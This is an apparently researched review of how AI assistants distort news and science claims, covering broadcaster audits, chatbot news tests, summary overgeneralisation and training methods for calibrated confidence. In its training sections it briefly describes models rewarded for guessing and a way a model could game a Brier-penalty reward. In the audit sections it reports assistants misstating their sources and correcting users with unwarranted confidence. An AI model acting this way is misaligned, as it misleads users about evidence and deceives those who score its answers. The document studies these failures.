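The verdict comes first and contains the only hedge about whether naps work. It is "probably not" instead of "no" because 80% confidence isn't enough for a flat denial about strokes. "One study of 4,000 adults" replaces both the dozen outlets and the vague "some reports", and can link to the paper. The past tense "had fewer strokes" describes the people in the study, so it is accurate without a "may".

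The third sentence makes explicit what "associated with" was supposed to convey. It states what the researchers didn't do and gives a specific rival explanation, which is the kind of caveat that had the larger effect in Bott and colleagues' experiment. The last sentence, which states what is missing, belongs there only if the assistant really looked. The answer has no date because nothing in it is likely to change this week. If the user had asked about "the new nap study", the assistant should have given the month it came out, in case the user meant another one.

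Nobody has tested these three replies on readers, so the evidence for preferring the last one comes from experiments with similar phrases. The wording should also change with the evidence. Suppose a large, well-run trial randomly assigned people to nap or not, and napping reduced strokes from 10 in 1,000 people to 9. The assistant should then drop the hedge and write, "Yes, slightly. In a large trial, napping cut strokes from 10 in 1,000 people to 9."

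## What assistants change when they relay news

An assistant can find a good report and still distort it. Like the press office, the agency and the aggregator in the nap story, it writes a new version of someone else's text, so researchers can compare that version with its sources. Most of these comparisons check whether the assistant got the facts right, and fewer check whether a user could tell who made a claim and how good the evidence was.

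### The broadcasters' audit of 2025

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Thirty of the questions were the same everywhere. They came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers did not choose them to trip the assistants up. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

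Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one.

| Significant problem | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% |
| Missing context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 10% | 13% |

Sourcing problems included links to pages that didn't support the claim, answers with no links at all, and false statements about where information came from. Gemini produced 57% of the answers that had a significant sourcing problem. Without Gemini, 18% of answers would have had a significant sourcing problem, and about 34% would have had a significant problem of any kind. The assistants hardly differed in accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of their answers.

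The broadcasters' wording may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Journalists found false or uncheckable statements about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and at most 4% of any other assistant's. People who don't ask for a particular outlet might see such statements less often.

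The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They rechecked every problem rated significant, but the share of answers with a significant problem still ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, probably partly because some rated more strictly than others.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the audit, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistants were already improving at the time. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often assistants fail now, but the examples still show what can go wrong.

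### How answers lose track of the source

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the failures into types and gives examples of each. Several of these types affect what a user can learn about a claim's evidential status.

Assistants can credit agency copy to the outlet that reprinted it. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Perplexity how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity credited its answer with the words "According to RTBF". The RTBF articles it cited came almost entirely from news agencies, which were named in the bylines. A user who then read the same death toll in an AFP story in a newspaper could think that two newsrooms had established it.

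Assistants sometimes attribute experts' claims to the news outlet that reported them. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News with statements about climate change, but none of its five links led to CBC. CBC's journalists could find such statements only in the broadcaster's interviews with outside experts. Copilot similarly credited an "analysis" to the German broadcaster ZDF, although the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

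Sometimes readers can't trace a claim to its source. In an answer about Elon Musk, Gemini attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

**Company publicity relayed as fact.** Asked what Nvidia is famous for, Gemini described the company's graphics cards as the "leading choice for gamers". Half of its sources were Nvidia's own pages, and the page it cited for this claim didn't support it. A journalist at the broadcaster Deutsche Welle thought the answer read like a press release. Assistants can relay official publicity in the same way. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it.

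**Overconfident tone.** ChatGPT wrote that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics" without attributing the claim to anyone. The claim may turn out to be right, but it is a political judgment. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of the questions. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when a good reporter would have said "we don't know".

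The toolkit also includes examples of assistants correcting users overconfidently. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested the user might be thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

An answer can also mislead even when every number in it is correct. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of those events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29, or 86%. Neither percentage describes all 219 events, because the 29 may not be typical. A reader who saw only ChatGPT's sentence would conclude that climate change had little to do with most of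 the 219 events.

Some errors probably came from earlier news reports. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had already reported the shorter phrase, and Radio-Canada's journalist thought ChatGPT had probably taken it from them. Checking the quotation against more news reports might only have made it look better supported.

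### Higher scores on fresher news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested newer models in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). For two weeks in February 2026, they used a model to write 150 questions a day from BBC articles in six languages, usually within a day of publication. Each question asked for a detail, such as a number, name or place, and had five possible answers. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions.

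Four of the chatbots got at least 90% right: Gemini 3 Flash (96%), Grok 4 (95%), Gemini 3 Pro (94%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90%). GPT-5 scored 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. The questions were about events that happened after the models were trained. With web search turned off, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the list of options, and overall accuracy was 87% with the list and about 71% without it. The two strongest models in that comparison lost 11 and 13 percentage points without the list. Most people ask about news without listing possible answers, so the lower figures are closer to ordinary use.

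This test and the broadcasters' audit conflict less than they appear to. The audit tested older models and rated whole answers, while Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact at a time. If an assistant gets each statement right with a probability of 0.95 and its errors are independent, a ten-statement answer has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of containing no errors.

#### Finding the wrong page

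Most of the 1,497 wrong answers happened because the chatbot didn't find the right information. In 39%, it found nothing useful, and in another 33%, it found a page on the same subject with different details. In only 3%, it found the right page but misread it.

For example, a BBC article in Hindi said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language reports said 10% to 12%. Chatbots that read the English reports gave the higher figure, correctly relaying a source other than the one the question was about. The researchers found this substitution especially often in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

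Even correct answers often came from somewhere other than the original article. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC asks many AI companies not to crawl its site, so a low figure may only mean that a company complies. The chatbots that didn't cite the BBC still answered most questions correctly from other pages. Some of those pages may have been independent reports and others copies, but a correct answer counts the same toward the accuracy score either way.

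#### Questions with a false premise

The same chatbots did much worse when a question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 English questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article attributed its figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform, so a model that chose 53% accepted a false attribution.

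| Model | Right answers | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On unaltered questions from the same days, these models scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's 19% is barely better than guessing among six options.

The second column may matter more to users. Claude often pointed out the false detail in its reasoning but then chose a wrong option and got no credit. In a conversation, a user who saw that objection would at least know something was wrong with the question. GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises and would usually give a user no such warning.

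These questions were designed to mislead, so ordinary users probably won't see failure rates this high. Chatbots did better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the testers put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and that the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood.

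One possible explanation is that people publish rebuttals of well-known propaganda but not of a single misattributed percentage. But a rebuttal isn't always enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked models about false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after it had written about the claims.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

In the main test by Suzgun and colleagues, an answer counted as right if it matched the BBC article. This is a sensible test of whether a chatbot can find and report a fact, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot conveys a claim's evidential status. If a question based on the nap agency's story were "What does an afternoon nap do to the risk of stroke?", the correct option would be "cuts it". A chatbot could get full marks by repeating the agency's overstatement, and it would have no way to point out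 that the study couldn't show this.

The test also provides little evidence of how often chatbots drop hedges. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 23 errors to a dropped or misapplied qualifier, such as reporting a "proposed" law as "enacted", but the questions mostly asked for concrete details, so there were few qualifiers to lose. Some qualifiers were already missing from the questions. In one case, an article's "more than 34%" had become "34%" in the list of options.

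An assistant can't describe the evidence for a claim if it gets the claim wrong, but accuracy alone isn't enough. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgment, subtly making conspiracy theories seem legitimate.

### Summaries that go further than the paper

Science news is a good place to look for lost evidential status, because researchers can compare a summary with the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, did this with 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

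- **Generics:** "people who napped" becomes "naps".
- **Present tense:** "had fewer strokes" becomes "have fewer strokes".
- **Advice:** "nappers had fewer strokes" becomes "people should nap".

The three prompts were a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies. This table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

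| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for five of the six models, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Dolan (2025), in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies*, suggests that a reminder about accuracy may make models write more authoritatively, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. An instruction that names what to keep, such as the past tense and the group studied, might work better than a general request, but the experiment didn't test one.

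Findings change easily in retelling, and Dolan's article is itself an example. Dolan writes that summaries from the newer models were "up to 73% more likely" to overgeneralise. In the paper, 73 is the difference between Llama's 93 broad summaries and the 20 broad abstracts. Ninety-three is more than four and a half times 20, whereas a 73% increase would give only about 35. An assistant that relied on the article would greatly understate the result.

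Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarise medical papers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds that a summary of a full article contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Journalists who write for the public might have done worse than these experts, given how often news stories overstate studies.

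A summary that makes a broader claim than its source can still be true. For example, "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is a generic claim in the present tense, and plenty of evidence supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary kept to the scope of its source, not whether its conclusion was justified.

#### Newer models

No one seems to have rerun this experiment on models from 2026. Peters and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT-5 often preferred a generic sentence to a more cautious one, advise caution in using it to summarise science. They suspect that training models to trust scientific sources, as a defence against misinformation, may also lead the models to accept scientific claims too readily. Models may also fail to allow for publication bias, the tendency of studies that found nothing to go unpublished.

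*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of 2026 models. It covers systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. It uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than they together justify.

To measure smoothing, they extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence limiting or contradicting it. An automated judge compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). These are the results for five of the seven systems on the largest set of questions.

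| System | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Severely smoothed (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The problem clearly persists in models newer than those Peters and Chin-Yee tested, although the two studies' percentages aren't comparable. Singha Roy and colleagues looked only at the main conclusions of long research reports, which combine many sources, and used an agent to search for counterevidence. A short answer about one news story gives a model less to smooth over.

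The researchers found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing. But GPT Luna was one of the two best systems even though it opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so how many pages a system opens can't be the main reason for the differences in the table.

### Reading only the abstract

An assistant checking a news story against a paper may be able to read only the abstract, because the rest is behind a paywall. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines what the assistant would miss. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, read about 14,000 articles from eight journals and rate how strongly each one stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

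In six of the journals, claims were weakest in the discussion section. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. So in medicine and the natural sciences, an assistant that matches the abstract's confidence may sound surer than the researchers do in their discussion. This fits the earlier finding that journalists overstate results taken from the sections where scientists discuss limitations.

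Thelwall didn't test whether assistants give overconfident answers after reading abstracts. He used one model and one publisher, and the model saw each full article at once, so its rating of one section may have influenced its rating of another. The study supports a modest precaution, which is that an assistant that has read only the abstract should say so when the user might assume it read the paper.

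### Summaries of summaries

A model may also summarise text that another model wrote. The EBU found that Gemini had cited a shared Gemini conversation as its source for a statement about Greenland. Generative search engines also cite AI-written web pages.

The figures from Peters and Chin-Yee give a rough idea of how overgeneralisation could build up over repeated summaries. With the plain request, DeepSeek raised the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 46, a net increase equal to about a third of the 80 careful texts. Suppose each new summary broadens the same share of the texts that are still careful, and none makes a broad conclusion narrower. The number of broad texts would then rise to 64 after two summaries and 75 after three. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would rise from 31 after one summary to 40 after two and 49 after three.

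These are projections from a single round of summarising, and a real chain could behave differently. For example, a text that is already short may change less the next time. But the loss is hard to reverse. If one summary of the nap study leaves out that nobody assigned the 4,000 adults to nap, the next model can't restore this without opening the paper.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The same misleading sentence can result from a bad search, careless reading or poor wording, and each needs a different fix. This table lists each failure, a sign of it that a user or tester can look for, and the step that probably went wrong. Several of the signs can be seen only by opening the links.

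| Failure | Visible sign | Step that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agency copy credited to an outlet | "According to" an outlet whose byline names an agency | Tracing the claim |
| Sourcing claim with no link | A named outlet, but no link or a link to someone else | Citing the source |
| Expert's opinion credited to a newsroom | A broadcaster that "emphasises" or "argues" something | Attributing the claim |
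| Publicity relayed as fact | Promotional wording, with links to the company itself | Judging the source |
| Overconfident tone | A sweeping judgment with no author and no stated basis | Wording the answer |
| Missing context | A count that doesn't say how many cases anyone examined | Choosing what to include |
| Details from a different report | The right subject, but another period, place or group | Searching |
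| False premise accepted | A detail that appears in the question but in none of the sources | Checking the question |
| Overgeneralised finding | Present tense, with no mention of who took part | Summarising |
| Smoothed conclusion | One firm verdict, although the linked pages disagree | Combining the evidence |
| Abstract treated as the whole paper | A link to an abstract, and no limitations in the answer | Reading |
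| Summary of a summary | A link to an AI-written page instead of the original | Choosing what to read |

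## Training models to hedge according to the source

Assistants sound too sure about the news partly because of how developers score answers in training. Researchers have found ways to reward models for stating their confidence honestly, and several work well on trivia and mathematics. Adapting them to claims a model has only from someone else's report would take different training data, most of which doesn't seem to exist yet.

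### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, writing it down earns 0.4 points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading, however unsure the test-taker is. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

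Most of the tests that developers compete on use this kind of grading. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain. They argue that adding a few tests of honesty won't change this as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

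"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75.

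Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because training still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing decisive. The proposed scoring would help, but it only allows for answering or declining to answer. Neither is right when a user asks whether naps prevent strokes and one observational study has found a link. The assistant should mention the study and say how likely it makes the claim.

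### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier penalty, the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome, suits such answers better. Take a claim with a 0.4 chance of being true:

- **Stating 0.9** costs 0.4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.004 + 0.486 = 0.49 on average.
- **Stating 0.4** costs 0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24 on average.

More generally, a model that states *q* when the true chance is *p* receives an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The model can't avoid the first term, because the claim is uncertain. The second term, here 0.5² or 0.25, is the penalty for misstating the chance.

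A model that chooses its own answers could cheat this penalty. It could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

Reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus the Brier penalty

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². An answer with a 0.4 chance of being right earns 0.16 and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its real chance of being right. This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, the honest 0.4 answer would earn 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

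### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the output you want. *Faithful uncertainty tuning*, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), makes these examples from the model's own answers. It samples several answers to a question and uses how consistently the model makes each assertion as a measure of confidence. It then matches each confidence level to a phrase, such as "unlikely" for confidence between 0.2 and 0.3. A second model works the phrase into the sentence, and the first model trains on the result.

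The aim is to change how firmly the model states its claims without changing the claims. The repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once, during training.

### Rewarding what a reader would believe

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, introduced a different idea, which is to judge a text by the forecasts it leads a reader to make. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can give well-calibrated answers to related questions. Their training works like this:

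1. Turn a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. Have the model, Llama 2 7B, write several paragraphs, and have a stronger model merge them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, the merged version gives that band a 90% chance.
3. Fine-tune Llama on the merged paragraphs, so that it learns to include statements of confidence.
4. Have Llama write new paragraphs. A simulated reader, which is also a trained model, reads each one and assigns probabilities to the possible answers to the original question.
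5. Reward Llama with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 earns −0.11, 0.4 earns −0.92, and a probability near 0 brings a very large penalty.

Steps 4 and 5 are reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The logarithmic rule is safe here because the reader's forecast is about the question itself, so a deliberately wrong paragraph would lead the reader away from the right answer and score very badly.

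On new trivia questions, the reader's forecasts had a calibration error of 0.108, compared with 0.367 when the researchers trained Llama for accuracy alone. Fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning gave 0.166. Human readers, whom the researchers told to ignore what they already knew, showed nearly the same improvement, with 0.116 compared with 0.404. The training helped less on unfamiliar biomedical questions, where the error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for accuracy training alone.

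This kind of reward seems especially suitable for secondhand claims, because a model can't earn it just by attributing them accurately. A reader forecasting whether naps prevent strokes needs to know what the study was able to show.

However, the simulated reader would have to misread text as people do. Many people take "is associated with a lower risk" as a causal claim, and a simulated reader that interpreted the phrase as a statistician does would reward wording that misleads those people. Developers could train the simulated reader on forecasts from human readers, though nobody seems to have done this for news.

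### Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule

Damani and colleagues have the model state its confidence as a number instead of using a reader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the relevant ones, so the model sometimes had too little evidence.

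Training for right answers alone left a calibration error of 0.37, and the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62% instead of 63%. On six other sets of questions, training for right answers alone raised the average calibration error from the original model's 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the penalty lowered it to 0.21.

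Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, got similar results on factual questions. Their reward is 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is here the stated confidence. This is Damani and colleagues' formula multiplied out. After training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

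The method is less reliable than these two results suggest. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, tried the reward from Damani and colleagues on three other models with the same family of questions and got calibration errors of 0.18 to 0.24 instead of 0.03. Their training set-up differed and they were promoting a rival method, but the gap is large.

#### Confidence levels a model never tries

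Results may be weak partly because a model can't learn when to say "40%" if it hardly ever says it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the model's own outputs, and the paper proves that the adjustment to any confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it.

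Training may make a model's average confidence accurate without teaching the model which answers to doubt. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a balanced range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2. The average target still equals the share that were right (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4). The model learns reasoning only from the right answers, so it doesn't pick up bad arguments along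 with the low confidence targets. Across 16 benchmarks, this fine-tuning improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with comparable accuracy.

#### Training on agreement between answers

Some researchers train models using the agreement among repeated answers. In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) sample a group of answers, measure how widely they differ, and train only the words in which the model expresses its uncertainty. Yu and colleagues don't ask the model to state its confidence as a number because, they argue, that number can change when the same answer is worded differently. They reward right answers for agreeing with the rest of the group and wrong ones for disagreeing, so that agreement becomes a better guide to whether an answer is right.

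### Rewriting the finished answer

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and change its answers afterwards. Language models first rate how confident an answer sounds. A formula then corrects the average rating *m*:

Corrected log-odds = *w* × ln(*m* / (1 − *m*)) + *b*

The researchers fit *w* and *b* to answers they already know to be right or wrong. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.7, for example, an answer that sounds 90% sure is corrected to 60%, and one that sounds 50% sure to 33%. The system looks up hedging phrases that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and another model rewrites the answer with them.

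The method also works when it starts from token probabilities or agreement between answers, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Its main weakness for public use is that language models, not people, rated how confident each phrase sounds.

This table collects the main results. The comparisons differ, so it doesn't rank the methods.

| Method | Tested on | Compared with | Calibration error |
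|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Trivia | Training for accuracy | 0.367 → 0.108 |
| Damani and colleagues | Questions on supplied paragraphs | Training for accuracy | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Training for accuracy | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Guo and colleagues | Factual questions | The original model | 0.383 → 0.049 |
| Yu and colleagues, with a Qwen model | Four sets of factual questions | The original model | 0.26 → 0.11 |
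| Shi and colleagues | Trivia | Asking the model directly | 0.551 → 0.031 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Exam questions, reading comprehension, common misconceptions | The original answers | Up to 58% lower |

### What these methods leave out

Most of these methods teach a model to predict whether its answer will match an answer key. That is useful for trivia, where the key is nearly always right. But if someone based the key on the wire story about naps, the answer marked correct would be that naps cut the risk of stroke, and training would reward the model for being sure of it.

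Methods based on agreement have a similar problem, because a model that has read twelve reprints of one report may give the same answer every time. The training target would then be complete certainty, however weak the report was.

Correcting confidence afterwards doesn't solve this either if one formula covers every kind of claim. In the earlier example, the assistant gives 1,000 claims a confidence of 0.8, but 44% of the press-release claims and 84% of the others are true. Because 80% of the claims are true overall, the formula would leave every 0.8 unchanged. A developer could fit one formula to press-release claims and another to the rest, which would give 0.44 and 0.84. This extension seems easy and promising, but it is only a proposal.

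Two projects come closer to teaching a model to judge evidence. Damani and colleagues removed relevant paragraphs, so the right level of confidence depended partly on the text that remained. *NOVA* (2026) trains a model's stated confidence using questions that come with irrelevant or contradictory search results. An assistant that has learned to notice missing or conflicting evidence is better prepared to assess news claims, but it would still need to learn to doubt a clear, relevant and uncontradicted statement because of who made it.

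### Building training data for relayed claims

#### Claims that were later confirmed or corrected

News archives contain many claims that were later confirmed or refuted. A developer could give a model the pages available on the evening of AP's missile alert, ask whether Russian missiles had hit Poland, and use the Brier penalty to score its answer against what was later established. The scoring method is well tested, but using it on dated news claims is a proposal.

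The pages must all come from before the outcome was known, and the model must not have learned the outcome in its earlier training. The developer also needs evidence confirming the true claims. The absence of a correction isn't enough, because newspapers leave most of their errors uncorrected.

Choosing claims from a list of corrections would also make the model overestimate how often news is wrong. Suppose 97% of a certain kind of claim are true, but the training set contains equal numbers of confirmed and corrected ones. A model that can't tell them apart will learn to assign each a 50% probability of being true when it should assign 97%. It would be better to choose the claims at random first, and then find out whether they were confirmed or corrected.

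#### The same claim with different provenance

A developer could teach a model that provenance matters by writing several versions of a story that differ only in provenance. One version might attribute a claim to an official who was in the room, and another to an official who heard about it from someone else. Another pair might contrast three independent reports with three reprints of the same report. Any difference in the right level of confidence between versions must then be due to the provenance.

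Developers can use invented worlds to set how confident a model should be in a source's claims. They can create one source that is right 80% of the time and another that is right 50% of the time, and generate true and false claims accordingly. Researchers have already tested models by swapping sources' track records, and others have retrained a small model to resist being swayed by repetition. The next step would be to train a model to match its stated confidence to a source's record.

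The Brier penalty gives a model only a weak incentive to hedge according to the source. If the two sources make equally many claims, a model that outputs 0.65 regardless of source has an average penalty of 0.2275. A model that correctly outputs 0.8 for one source and 0.5 for the other has an average penalty of 0.205. The random outcomes of individual claims can easily obscure this difference of 0.0225, so the model might need a great many examples to learn to distinguish the sources. In an invented world, the developer can avoid this noise by using 0.8 and 0.5 directly as the training targets.

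#### Press releases paired with papers

Researchers have collected hundreds of press releases with the papers they describe and labelled how strongly each states its claims. They have also trained programs to detect exaggeration. Using such pairs to train how an assistant answers is still a proposal, and it could teach the assistant two things.

If a training example includes both the paper and the press release, the model can learn to compare them and answer from the paper. If it includes only the release, the model can learn how much to discount releases of that kind, which an assistant needs when the paper is behind a paywall. In both cases, the target answer should reflect what the study's design can support. Many papers on observational studies already contain causal claims, and a model trained to copy their wording would learn the same mistake.

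| Training data | What researchers have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Claims later confirmed or corrected | Scoring-rule rewards on questions with answer keys | The same rewards on dated news, with only the pages available then |
| The same claim with different provenance | Tests that swap sources' records; training with missing or contradictory passages | Training confidence to follow the source's record and the number of independent reports |
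| Press releases paired with papers | Labelled pairs and programs that detect exaggeration | Training an assistant to answer from such pairs |

### Changing the pipeline instead of the model

Developers can also change the steps around a model without retraining it, which is attractive when a company builds an assistant on someone else's model.

#### Carrying the source with each claim

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, a system that summarises several news articles while tracking the source of every claim. A language model breaks each article into single claims and copies out the words that support each one. A program then searches the article for those words, records their position, and discards any claim whose quotation it can't find.

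Next, CAMS groups claims with the same meaning and keeps each claim's position. It checks that grouped claims imply each other, which keeps "30 killed" and "47 killed" apart, and it flags contradictions. When the model writes the summary, it must end each sentence with the labels of the groups it used. A program looks up the labels in a stored table, so every sentence can be traced to a specific passage, even if the model has misunderstood that passage. A final check removes or repairs sentences that the passages don't seem to support.

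CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources for facts backed by more than one article, while the closest earlier method found 38%. It reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts between articles. A model that summarized the articles with ordinary citations did so for 18%, and usually gave one version as if everyone agreed. People took 9 seconds to check a claim from CAMS and 31 seconds to check one with ordinary citations.

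CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single request to a model and adds 65 seconds per summary. Since each check is 22 seconds faster, a reader recovers that time after checking three claims. The system therefore makes sense for a journalist or lawyer who will check the result, but makes less sense for someone who wants a quick answer.

Repetition in secondhand news would be a problem for CAMS, which treats a claim as more important when more articles contain it. Twelve reprints would push "naps cut strokes" to the top and give it twelve citations, so an assistant would have to remove the copies first. Guan also points out that attribution shows only that the sources support a statement, and the sources may be wrong.

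#### Passing notes to the writing step

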